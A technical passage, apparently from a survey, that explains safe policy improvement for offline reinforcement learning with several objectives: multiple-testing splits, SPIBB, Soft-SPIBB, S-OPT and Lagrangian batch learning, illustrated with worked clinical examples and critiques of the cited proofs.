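- For the average rewards, the error, as a fraction of the largest possible reward, is at most √((2/n) · ln(2SA · d / δ″)) everywhere and on every objective, except with probability δ″.

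The factor 2^S appears because the total error is small only if the estimated probability of every set of next states is close to the true probability, and there are 2^S such sets. The number of objectives, d, appears only in the second margin because all the objectives share the same transitions.

To use one margin e for both, set the two expressions equal. This requires 2^S/δ′ = d/δ″, or δ″ = dδ′/2^S. The total failure probability is then δ = δ′ + δ″ = δ′(1 + d/2^S). Solving for δ′ and substituting it into the first margin gives:

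e = √( (2/n) · ln( 2SA(2^S + d) / δ ) )

The number of objectives is added to 2^S inside a logarithm. With 10 states, 2^S is 1,024, so going from one objective to seventeen raises the sum from 1,025 to 1,041. With 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this increases the number of records needed by about 0.1 percent.

Extra objectives loosen the bound only slightly because it is already very loose with one. In the sepsis data, the model has 752 states and 25 actions, and the logarithm in the bound is about 535 at δ = 0.05. The treatment that clinicians chose most often in a given state appears about 138 times on average, which gives a margin of about 2.8. The total absolute difference between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2, so the bound is useless even for a typical common treatment.

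### Uneven splits

Where the failure probability δ has to be split, the shares don't have to be equal. Any shares δ₁, δ₂ and so on are valid if they add up to at most δ, and it is usually better to give more to the noisiest objective.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish bounds on two costs together, each within 0.03 of its estimate, with δ = 0.05. The paired difference for minor side effects has a standard deviation of 0.1 per record, and the one for serious harm has a standard deviation of 0.5. The records needed are:

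| Share for minor side effects | Share for serious harm | Records for minor side effects | Records for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 | 1,067 |
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 74 | 798 |

Both bounds use the same records, so the hospital needs the larger number in each row. The uneven split reduces the data needed by about a quarter. Giving serious harm an even larger share of δ would lower the requirement only a little, because its bound would still need about 750 records with the whole 0.05. A larger share would also make the other bound less trustworthy, since the normal approximation is least reliable at very small error levels.

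The most serious harms are often rare, which makes their estimates noisy, so an efficient split of the failure probability can give the loosest test to the outcome that matters most. A hospital might reasonably refuse to do that. With a single candidate policy that must pass every test, it can test deaths at 0.01 and everything else at 0.05, and the overall failure probability is still at most 0.05.

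The user has to choose the shares of δ before seeing the results. Otherwise the user could move most of δ to whichever test had nearly passed, and the total failure probability could exceed δ. The FDA likewise tells drug companies in its guidance to specify all their outcomes and analyses in advance.

### Testing in order

Clinical trials often test outcomes in a fixed order. Statisticians rank the claims before the trial, test each at the full level δ, and stop at the first one that fails. They don't need to split δ among the claims, because they can accept a false claim only if they reach the first false one on the list and it passes by error, which happens with probability at most δ.

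Trials often put the main measure of benefit first and secondary ones after it. For a new policy, a sensible order is harm first, then benefit. The clinic could rank its claims like this:

1. The candidate causes no more harm than the baseline.
2. Its reward is no lower.
3. Its reward is higher by at least 0.05.

A p-value is the smallest level at which a test would pass. Suppose the three p-values, in testing order, are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. At δ = 0.05, ordered testing establishes the first two claims, which is enough to deploy the candidate. An equal split would test each claim at 0.017 and establish none of them. If instead the p-value for harm, which is tested first, is 0.06, ordered testing stops there and establishes nothing, however strong the evidence for a higher reward. An equal split could still establish the claim about reward, but that claim alone wouldn't be enough for the clinic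 to deploy the candidate.

If the clinic only needs to decide whether to deploy, the all-must-pass rule is enough, and the tests can be run in any order. Ordered testing lets the clinic make further claims, such as the third one above, without weakening the tests that decide deployment.

Testing several candidates in order also avoids dividing δ by k. Suppose the clinic ranks its ten mixtures from closest to the baseline to furthest from it. It tests each at the full δ on every objective, stops at the first mixture that fails and deploys the last one that passed. It can deploy a bad mixture only if the first bad one in the ranking passes by error, so the failure probability is at most δ. Sawarni and colleagues' method needs δ/k because it keeps testing after a failure. The disadvantage of stopping is that an unlucky early failure ends the search.

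### A safe procedure that seldom accepts anything

Running every test at the full δ controls the error probability, but a good candidate still has to pass all the tests. If it passes each test with probability 0.9, independently, it passes all five of five tests with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and all seventeen of seventeen with probability 0.17. This could be a serious obstacle for a language model with a separate test for each category of harm.

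Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct each test's power, its chance of passing a good candidate, instead of its error level. By the union bound, all d tests pass a good candidate with probability at least 0.9 if each fails it with probability at most 0.1/d. The table gives the number of records this takes, relative to a single objective tested at δ = 0.05. It assumes that the candidate is equally far from the limit, and the data equally noisy, on every objective.

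| Objectives | Power needed per test | Each test at δ | Each test at δ/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 17 | 0.994 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Avoiding the split saves a good deal of data, but seventeen objectives still need twice as many records as one.

The test results are rarely independent in practice. If five tests each pass with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them pass can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how the results are related. For example, if the log contains many records with large importance weights, the candidate's estimated reward and estimated cost may both be too high, which makes it more likely to pass the reward test and less likely to pass the cost test.

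The slack matters even more than the number of tests. If the clinic allows no slack, a candidate with exactly the same cost as the baseline is at the limit of the test, so it passes only about 5 percent of the time, however many records there are. With four such costs and independent results, it would pass all four tests about 6 times in a million. Without slack, the clinic will almost never deploy a candidate unless it truly improves on every objective.

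Schultzberg and colleagues plan guardrail tests by assuming that the true change is zero and choosing enough data to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. In the clinic, with a standard deviation of 0.122 and a slack of 0.01, the test needs about 1,280 records for a 90 percent chance of passing. Halving the slack quadruples that number.

The estimated-model approach can become too cautious even though extra objectives add almost nothing to its margin. In Satija and colleagues' simulations, both of their methods mostly returned the baseline once there were more than seventeen signals. This is probably because few policies are at least as good as the baseline on so many signals at once, since the logarithmic term can't explain it.

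Some tests have more power at the same error limit, but with them stronger evidence can turn a pass into a fail. For two independent test statistics, Saikali and Berger construct a test that accepts a product if both p-values are below 0.05, or both are between 0.05 and 0.10, or both are between 0.10 and 0.15, and so on up to 0.5. A product with p-values of 0.06 and 0.06 would pass, while one with 0.06 and 0.04 would fail. Under certain conditions, the all-must-pass test is the most powerful one in which better evidence can never turn a pass into a fail. Saikali and Berger's test would also be invalid for most policy comparisons, because reward and cost come from the same records and so aren't independent.

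## Changing the baseline only where data are plentiful: multi-objective baseline bootstrapping

A statistical test can judge a candidate policy only after another method has proposed it. Baseline bootstrapping instead builds the safety condition into the search by limiting where the new policy may depart from the baseline. Researchers first developed it for a single reward, and each separate cost requires one extra condition.

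### A threshold on the number of records

Laroche and colleagues call their method SPIBB, for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It has four steps:

1. Count how often the data contain each action in each state.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N records as uncertain.
3. Build the estimated model from the same counts.
4. Find the policy with the highest return in the estimated model, among those that take every uncertain action exactly as often as the baseline does.

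The last step is easy to compute. In each state, the uncertain actions keep their baseline probabilities, and the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

Suppose that in one state the baseline chooses treatments 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An action's advantage is how much better it is to take that action now and follow the baseline afterwards than to follow the baseline throughout. Let the estimated reward advantages be −1, 1 and 3. Their average under the baseline is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0, because the baseline has no advantage over itself.

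If only treatment 3 falls short of the threshold, it keeps its probability of 0.1 and treatment 2 receives the other 0.9. The average advantage rises from 0 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If treatment 3 passes the threshold, it receives all the probability. If treatments 2 and 3 both fall short, the policy stays the same, because treatment 1's probability can't be moved to either of them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's loss against the baseline is at most

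(4·v_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ) )

minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. S and A again count the states and actions, and v_max is the largest absolute value a return can take. An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues has a similar form, but there N is the smallest count in the whole dataset, so one rare action is enough to ruin the bound. In SPIBB the user chooses N, and rare actions simply stay as they are.

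A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy take uncertain actions less often than the baseline, but not more often. If treatment 3 has only four records and all four patients did badly, SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.1, while the variant can drop the treatment. The variant has no safety proof, since treatment 3 may be much better than it looks from four records. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the variant was still safer than SPIBB and usually performed better.

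### An error budget in place of the threshold

An action with 9 records is almost as uncertain as one with 11, but a threshold of 10 freezes the first and frees the second completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Each state-action pair has an error term e(x, a), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as its number of records n grows. In every state x, the new policy must satisfy

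Σ_a e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

Moving probability to or from an action uses the budget in proportion to that action's error. The method, Soft-SPIBB, therefore allows small changes to actions with little data and larger changes to actions with more. SPIBB is the special case in which uncertain actions have an infinite error and all others have an error of ε/2. The absolute changes in one state can't add up to more than 2, so changes to the actions with finite error never exceed the budget.

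In the example state, let the errors be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and let ε be 0.12. With ten states, three actions, two objectives and δ = 0.05, the margin from the previous section gives an error of 0.1 at about 2,800 records and 0.3 at about 310. Probability can move in three useful ways:

- From treatment 1 to treatment 3, each unit of probability adds 4 to the advantage and uses 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of budget, a gain of 10 per unit of budget.
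- From treatment 1 to treatment 2, it adds 2 and uses 0.3, a gain of 6.7.
- From treatment 2 to treatment 3, it adds 2 and uses 0.5, a gain of 4.

The best choice is to use the whole budget on the first move, which shifts a probability of 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. The new policy is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and its average reward advantage is 1.2.

Nadjahi and colleagues solve this problem either exactly or with a faster approximate rule. The rule takes probability from the action with the lowest value and gives it to the action with the largest gain per unit of its error. On randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions, the approximate rule outperformed SPIBB on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs.

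### Adding the costs

Satija and colleagues' S-OPT algorithm extends Soft-SPIBB to d objectives. In the steps below, lower values are better for each cost.

1. Build the estimated model. It has one set of transition probabilities and, for each state-action pair, an average value of every objective.
2. Compute the error term e(x, a) for each state-action pair, using the combined margin e from the previous section.
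3. Evaluate the baseline in the estimated model on each objective k. This gives the advantages Adv_k(x, a).
4. Starting from the baseline, compute the value of each action on a weighted sum of the objectives. The user sets the weights λ.
5. In each state, choose the action probabilities that maximize this weighted value, subject to the error budget and one advantage constraint per objective. The average advantage Σ_a π(a|x) · Adv_k(x, a) must be at least 0 for the reward and at most 0 for each cost.
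6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Step 5 is a linear program except for the absolute values in the budget. The standard remedy is to replace each one with an extra variable z(a) that must be at least π(a|x) − π_b(a|x) and at least π_b(a|x) − π(a|x). The objective and constraints are then all linear in the unknowns, and ordinary software can solve the program. On a small simulated grid, S-OPT took about five seconds, compared with three for methods without the budget.

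The baseline always meets these constraints, because it uses no budget and its average advantage is zero on every objective. If the user picks bad weights, the new policy may improve the wrong objective, but in the estimated model it won't be worse than the baseline on any objective.

In the example state, the three treatments also have cost advantages of 0, −1 and 3, so treatment 3 is the best for reward and the worst for cost. If the user puts all the weight on reward, Soft-SPIBB's policy of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has an average cost advantage of 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.9, so the cost goes up.

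To meet the cost constraint, treatment 2 must gain three times as much probability as treatment 3, since treatment 3 adds 3 to the cost and treatment 2 removes 1. Let treatment 3 gain t and treatment 2 gain 3t, both taken from treatment 1. This uses 0.4t + 0.3 × 3t = 1.3t of the budget, so t = 0.12/1.3 ≈ 0.092. The new policy is about (0.231, 0.577, 0.192).

| Method | Policy | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Budget used |
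|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPIBB, with treatment 3 uncertain | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.18 |
| Soft-SPIBB | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| S-OPT | (0.231, 0.577, 0.192) | 0.92 | 0 | 0.12 |

SPIBB ignores cost, so although it looks best here, the cost fell only because the frozen treatment happened to be the expensive one. SPIBB also made a larger change than the budget of 0.12 allows.

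A weight on cost can't replace the constraint. With a weight below about 0.31 relative to the reward, the best policy within the budget is still (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which raises the cost by 0.9. Above 0.31, the best policy is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which lowers the cost by 0.4 but gains only 0.8 on reward. The two policies tie at 0.31, and S-OPT's solution is a mixture of them.

### Why each objective needs its own constraint

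With a single reward, the first round of the search meets the advantage constraint automatically. The algorithm picks the best policy within the budget, and the baseline is within the budget, so the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline. With several objectives, the same argument shows only that the weighted sum is no worse than the baseline's.

The performance difference lemma shows why advantages are the right quantity to constrain. For any objective k,

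J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ_x ρ(x) · Σ_a π(a|x) · Adv_k(x, a)

Here ρ(x) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in state x. The total change is the average of the advantages in each state, weighted by ρ(x) and multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Satija and colleagues' printed version omits this factor, which affects the size of the change but not its sign. If a policy had an average cost advantage of 0.9 in every state, as Soft-SPIBB's did in the example, then at γ = 0.99 its total cost would exceed the baseline's by 0.9/0.01 = 90.

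If the average advantage is at least zero in every state, the whole sum is at least zero, whatever the shares ρ(x) are. This matters because nobody knows how often the new policy will visit each state in the real environment. A constraint on the total alone would let the policy raise the cost in one state and make up for it in another, which works only if the estimated model is right about how often each state occurs.

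The price is that S-OPT rejects some good policies. It won't accept a small rise in cost in one state for a large fall in another, even when the data strongly support the exchange. The constraints can also freeze a state altogether. Suppose the example state has a second cost with advantages of −1, 2 and 0. Then no change to the baseline satisfies all three constraints:

- If treatment 3 gains probability, treatment 2 must gain three times as much to hold down the first cost, and this raises the second cost.
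- If treatment 3 loses probability, treatment 2 must gain at least twice as much to keep up the reward, and this raises the second cost too.
- If treatment 3 stays at 0.1, any change to treatment 2 lowers the reward or raises the second cost.

S-OPT must keep the baseline here for any ε and any weights. This helps explain why it mostly returned the baseline in the tests with more than seventeen signals. A user could relax each constraint by a small amount η, which would add η/(1 − γ) to the permitted loss, or 1 when γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01.

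### The guarantee and its proof

The advantage constraints protect the objectives only in the estimated model. The error budget limits how much worse things can be in the real environment. Satija and colleagues apply a theorem of Nadjahi and colleagues to each objective in turn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on every objective, from any starting state, is at most

ε · v_max / (1 − γ)

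The proof starts from the performance difference lemma in the real environment. Let Q_k(x, a) be the true value, on objective k, of taking action a in state x and following the baseline afterwards. The lemma makes the change in return depend on Σ_a (π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)) · Q_k(x, a) in each state. Split the true value Q_k into the estimate from the model and the error in that estimate:

- The estimated part can't make an objective worse, because of the advantage constraint.
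- The error for each action is at most e(x, a) · v_max, with probability at least 1 − δ for all actions and states at once. Multiplied by the changes in probability and summed, the errors come to at most ε · v_max, because of the budget.

The discounted time over all states adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

S-OPT has no separate setting for the slack ζ. A user who wants a slack of ζ has to choose ε = ζ(1 − γ)/v_max. The same ε applies to every objective, so if v_max is taken separately for each one, an objective with a wider range of values has a proportionally larger slack.

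### How loose the bound is

Satija and colleagues' grid world has γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal, so v_max is about 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the bound permits a loss of 0.1 × 1,000/0.01 = 10,000. An episode lasts at most 200 steps and each step gives a reward of −1, so discounted returns lie between about −87 and 1,000. No policy can be more than about 1,100 worse than another, so the bound rules out no policy.

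To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the user would need ε = 0.0001. By the formula for the error terms, with 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, S-OPT could then move half the probability from one action to another only if each of the two actions had about 16 billion records. The largest dataset in these experiments had 2,000 episodes, or at most 400,000 steps.

The theorem can't explain why S-OPT still kept its failure rate under 10 percent on these grids at ε = 0.1. The likely reason is that its policies stayed close to the baseline. If the 400,000 steps were spread evenly over the 400 state-action pairs, each pair would have 1,000 records and an error of about 0.4. A budget of 0.1 would then let S-OPT move about 13 percent of the probability in each state. With ten episodes, it could move less than 1 percent. The advantage constraints also help by ruling out changes that look harmful in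 the data.

The failure probability δ has almost no effect on S-OPT. In the grid world, raising δ from 0.1 to 1 shrinks the error terms by only about 1.5 percent, because 2^S dominates the logarithm. Soft-SPIBB's developers therefore proposed fixing δ at 1 and tuning only ε, and Satija and colleagues did this for the sepsis data. At δ = 1, the theorem holds with probability at least zero, which is no guarantee, so the user has to judge by other means whether the policy produced by the chosen ε is safe.

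SPIBB's bound is no tighter. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested SPIBB on a simulated boat that drifts towards a waterfall and earns more the closer it gets without going over. The problem has 25 positions and 5 actions, with γ = 0.95. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 at δ = 0.05, they calculate that SPIBB needs N = 1,832,114 records of an action in a given position before it may change how often the policy takes that action there. The baseline scored 29.5, so even this guarantee would allow a score of 21.5, only slightly above the 20.7 of a policy that acts at random. When they ignored the guarantee and tuned N for performance, the best value was 7.

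### Gaps in the proofs

Scholl and colleagues also found errors in the theory of Soft-SPIBB. The first of Nadjahi and colleagues' two theorems, the bound that S-OPT uses, requires an advantage constraint. Soft-SPIBB satisfies this constraint if it stops after one round, because the first round maximizes the baseline's action values. Later rounds maximize the current policy's action values, so the resulting policy may have a negative advantage over the baseline in some states.

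For the full algorithm, Nadjahi and colleagues relied on the second theorem, which drops the advantage constraint but assumes that the error grows, on average, by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next. Suppose a state has 100 records, and its only action leads with equal probability to one of four final states. Each final state has about 25 records, so its error is twice as large. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most about 1.05. Scholl and colleagues prove that for any γ between 0 and 1, some environments break the assumption. On randomly generated problems with γ above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it.

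S-OPT avoids this problem because its advantage constraints always compare the new policy with the baseline, however many rounds it runs. But a second gap affects the first theorem. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in each action's estimated value. The inequality applies to averages of independent observations, and a value from the estimated model isn't such an average, because it combines estimated rewards and transitions from every state that can follow. Scholl and colleagues write that they don't know how to apply the inequality here.

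Their repair estimates each action's value by averaging the returns that followed it in the data, and imposes the advantage constraint on these averages. The bound then holds in the same form, provided that the returns for each state-action pair are independent. Scholl and colleagues don't discuss S-OPT, but its guarantee comes from the same theorem, so it has the same gap. The same repair should work for S-OPT if it computes these averages for every objective and uses them for the advantages in its constraints. Nobody has shown that this gap makes the original version fail in practice.

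The repaired algorithm did almost as well as Soft-SPIBB on Scholl and colleagues' two test problems, so the advantage constraint reduced performance only slightly there. Its guarantee was still very loose. With a million steps of boat data and settings that guarantee a score of at least 21.5, the worst 1 percent of runs averaged 32.1, above the baseline's 29.5. A tighter error term that accounts for how much the observed returns vary raised this average to 35.4 with the same guarantee. The best possible policy scores 43.1.

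### Getting more from the same data

Later work has reduced the number of records these methods need. Each extension below guarantees or tests a single reward and has no separate cost, but some would be easier than others to combine with S-OPT's constraints.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tightened the SPIBB bound. Engelen and colleagues restate the result. The new bound treats each action as a series of steps with only two possible outcomes, which removes the factor 2^S. The threshold becomes

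N = (32 · v_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(8S²A²/δ)

(The square on ζ is missing in the restatement, but it follows from solving the bound for N.) For the boat, this lowers the threshold from about 1.8 million records to about 1 million, and a sharper version that uses the exact distribution of the errors lowers it to roughly 0.8 million. The reduction is larger in big problems. With the 752 states and 25 actions of the sepsis model, the logarithm falls from about 535 to 25, so the method needs about 22 times fewer records. The bound concerns the transition probabilities, which all objectives share, so it should carry over to several costs with little change, though a user would still have to add a constraint for each cost.

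Engelen and colleagues use knowledge of which transitions share a probability, without needing to know the probability itself. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. Standard SPIBB estimates it separately for each square, while their method pools the records. If fifty squares have 20 records each, the pooled count is 1,000, and far fewer actions stay frozen. Pooling would work equally well with separate costs, because it improves only the estimated model.

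Their second technique would need more care under a cost limit. It removes actions that an optimal policy would never take, whatever the unknown probabilities are, by comparing the values the policy could obtain if every chance event went against it and if every one went in its favor. This is sound for a single reward, but the best policy that meets a cost limit may need an action that is poor for reward. In the example state, treatment 3 is the best for reward, so pruning could leave it as the only choice, although it raises the cost by 3. Engelen and colleagues report that their techniques together make SPIBB more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude.

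SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB and S-OPT are also limited because they need the baseline's action probabilities. Hospital records, for example, show which treatment a doctor chose but not how likely the doctor was to choose it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB when these probabilities are estimated from the data. Satija and colleagues cite this result to argue that their method could also work with an estimated baseline.

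The guarantees also require a finite list of states, each with its own count. When states are continuous, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, almost no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues and Nadjahi and colleagues handle this with neural networks and pseudo-counts, which estimate how many records are similar to a given state and action. Nadjahi and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with nine actions, over 300 training runs, measuring similarity by the distance between states. With 10,000 records, both methods beat the baseline on average and in the worst 10 percent of runs, and the soft version did better. An ordinary neural network method trained on the same records averaged 0.22, and its worst 10 percent of runs almost always ended in the penalty for flying too fast, a score of −1. No theorem covers these versions, because the error terms depend on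 how well the chosen distance measures similarity.

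## Learning under cost limits with a Lagrangian game and fitted Q evaluation

Baseline bootstrapping keeps a new policy safe by keeping it close to the baseline. The method in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) lets the new policy differ from the baseline by any amount, but penalizes its constraint cost and adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the cost limit. The method learns from a fixed log, handles continuous states because it uses regression instead of counts, and doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities. Its cost limit is a number fixed in advance, and its guarantee depends on a condition that the user can't check.

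### The game

Le and colleagues treat everything as something to minimize. Their C(π) is the main objective written as a loss, which for a reward is minus the expected return. Their G(π) is the constraint cost, and τ is its limit. With several costs, G and τ are lists. The problem is to minimize C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ, and the method folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ·(G(π) − τ)

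The multiplier λ is a nonnegative penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. In the game, one player chooses the policy to minimize L, and the other chooses λ to maximize it. The second player gains by raising λ when the policy exceeds the cost limit and by lowering λ when the policy stays below it. The game therefore includes a search for the right penalty weight, so the user doesn't have to guess it.

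Suppose the baseline's cost and the cost limit are both 0.15, and there are only two policies to choose from. Policy 1 has reward 1.0 and cost 0.30, and policy 2 has reward 0.4 and cost 0.05. With a Lagrange multiplier λ on cost, their penalized rewards are 1.0 − 0.30λ and 0.4 − 0.05λ. These are equal at λ = 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so the better choice switches from policy 1 to policy 2 as λ rises past 2.4.

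Suppose the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and changes after each round by ten times the amount by which the chosen policy's cost exceeds the limit. Choosing policy 1 then raises the multiplier by 1.5, and choosing policy 2 lowers it by 1.0.

| Round | Price λ | Policy 1's value | Policy 2's value | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2 |
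| 4 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −0.05 | 0.225 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 1 |

In round 8 the Lagrange multiplier returns to 3.0, its value in round 3, so the same five rounds repeat. Policy 1 is chosen in two of every five. The multiplier never converges, but the average of the chosen policies approaches a mixture of 40 percent policy 1 and 60 percent policy 2, with a cost of 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15 and a reward of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. This mixture is the solution, although policy 1 alone exceeds the cost limit.

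### A round on logged data

With real data nobody has a list of policies and their costs, so each round has to learn a policy and then estimate what it costs:

1. Fitted Q iteration learns the best policy for the current prices, using c + λ·g as the loss at each step. Here c and g are the loss and cost in one record.
2. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the new policy's total loss and each of its costs.
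3. The algorithm adds the policy to the mixture, in which every round so far has equal weight, and averages the estimates.
4. It computes L_max, the mixture's value of L under the worst prices the second player could choose, and L_min, the lowest value that any policy could reach against the average price so far. Finding L_min takes another run of both procedures.
5. If L_max − L_min is at most a threshold ω, neither player could gain much by changing course, and the algorithm returns the mixture.
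6. Otherwise it updates the prices and starts again.

The multipliers may add up to at most a constant B, which the user sets. The update multiplies each one by e^(η(Ĝ − τ)), where η is a step size and Ĝ the estimated cost of the latest policy, and then rescales them all to respect B. The paper's appendix also gives an additive rule like the one in the example. Both rules are printed with a minus sign, which would lower the multiplier on a broken limit. The sign has to be plus, because the player choosing the multipliers maximizes L. *CSPO* (2026) also describes the standard update as increasing the multiplier whenever the cost is above the limit.

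In the example with B = 10, the mixture after 102 rounds contains 41 percent policy 1, with a cost of 0.153 and a gap of about 0.03. The paper's bound on the number of rounds is 16B²G_max²·ln(m + 1)/ω², where m is the number of costs and G_max is the largest total a cost can reach. For one cost between 0 and 1 and ω = 0.03, the bound is about 1.2 million rounds, so a user has to rely on the gap closing much sooner than the theory guarantees.

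### Fitted Q evaluation as repeated regression

Fitted Q evaluation estimates a policy's total cost by solving a chain of ordinary regression problems. Let Q_k(x, a) be the estimated cost of the next k steps if the first action in state x is a and policy π chooses every action after that. Starting from Q₀ = 0, each round builds a target for every record, which consists of a state x, an action a, a cost g and a next state x′:

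y = g + γ · Q_{k−1}(x′, π(x′))

It then fits Q_k to predict y from x and a.

Suppose a candidate gives drug A to stable patients and drug B to unwell ones, and γ = 0.9. In the records, 100 stable patients received A at no cost, and at the next visit 80 of them were stable and 20 unwell. Fifty unwell patients received B at a cost of 1 each, and all of them were stable at the next visit. With so few states, regression amounts to taking averages:

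| Regression | Stable, drug A | Unwell, drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.18 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.31 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 1.16 |
| Limit | 1.53 | 2.37 |

A stable patient's expected discounted cost under the candidate is therefore 1.53. Fitted Q iteration works the same way, except that its target uses the action with the lowest Q value in x′ instead of the action a given policy would take.

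The target uses the action the candidate would take next, regardless of what the baseline did. The method therefore needs no importance weights and avoids multiplying ratios over a long sequence. But the records must contain the candidate's action in each state it would reach. If no unwell patient ever received B, the regression must extrapolate the cost of giving it. If it predicts 0, the estimate for stable patients also falls to 0, with no warning in the output.

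### Deploying a mixture

To run the mixture, the user draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The average cost over episodes is 0.15, but 40 percent of patients are treated under a policy whose cost is twice the limit. If a clinic instead draws one policy and uses it for every patient, it exceeds the limit with probability 0.4.

The joint guarantee concerns expected values, so the mixture can satisfy it. If the baseline's reward is 0.5, policy 1 fails on cost and policy 2 fails on reward, but any mixture that gives policy 1 between 17 and 40 percent of the weight passes on both. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. For an advertising budget, only the average matters. A doctor, however, would have to explain to a patient that the choice between a more effective treatment and a less harmful one is made at random.

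Le and colleagues suggest picking a single policy from the mixture by its estimated performance. In the example, only policy 2 is within the limit, and choosing it lowers the reward from 0.64 to 0.4. The mixture can also be turned into one policy that randomizes at every step. In each state, it weights the policies by their share in the mixture and by how often each of them visits that state. The average reward and cost stay the same, but every patient faces the same rule. However, the visit frequencies are unknown and have to be estimated from the same limited data.

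The policy from the last round is convenient to deploy, but in the example it is policy 1 or policy 2, depending on when training stops. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that users ultimately deploy a single policy, and that good average performance over training doesn't ensure that the final policy is good or within its limits. Adding a regularization term to the game can make the last policy converge, but the paper's analysis assumes that the learner can interact with the environment, which a user with only a log can't do.

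### What the theorem guarantees

Let π̂ be the returned mixture, π* the best policy within the limits, and K the number of regressions in each fitted run. C_max is the largest possible total loss, V = C_max + B·G_max, and D measures how complex the regression functions are. The number of records n must be of the order of

(V⁴/ε²) · ( ln(K(m + 1)/δ) + D·ln(V²/ε²) + ln D )

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

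C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω + ((4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³) · (√β·ε + 2γ^(K/2)·V)

G(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(V + ω)/B + (√γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2)) · (√β·ε + 2γ^(K/2)·V/√(1 − γ))

The terms with ε are the error from having finite data, and the terms with γ^(K/2) are the error from stopping after K regressions. β measures how well the data cover the states and actions that policies could reach.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.
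- The regression functions are rich enough that the true target of each regression always belongs to the class.
- β is finite.

The cost bound as printed is useless because V contains B·G_max, so 2(V + ω)/B is at least 2G_max, and no policy's cost can exceed G_max. But a lemma in the proof gives the smaller term 2(C_max + ω)/B, which shrinks as B grows.

Even the smaller term is about 0.07 when C_max = 1, ω = 0.1 and B = 30, so with a cost limit of 0.10 the guarantee allows a cost of up to about 0.17, before any error from the data. Reducing the term to 0.01 requires B = 220, which multiplies the number of records needed by about 2,600 because n grows with V⁴.

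With the constants given in the appendix, the theorem requires about 14 trillion records for B = 30, G_max = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and K = 50, even with the simplest class of regression functions. With these values and γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying the reward error is about 30,600, although the return never exceeds 1. Like the bound for S-OPT, this one shows how the error depends on each quantity but can't be used to certify a policy in practice.

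The proof bounds the estimation errors of each round's policy with probability 1 − δ and then averages over the rounds. For the bounds to hold for all the rounds together, δ has to be divided among them, which the theorem doesn't do. Because δ is inside a logarithm, dividing it among a million rounds would add only about 14 to a bracket that is already 29 in the calculation above, so the user would need about 50% more records.

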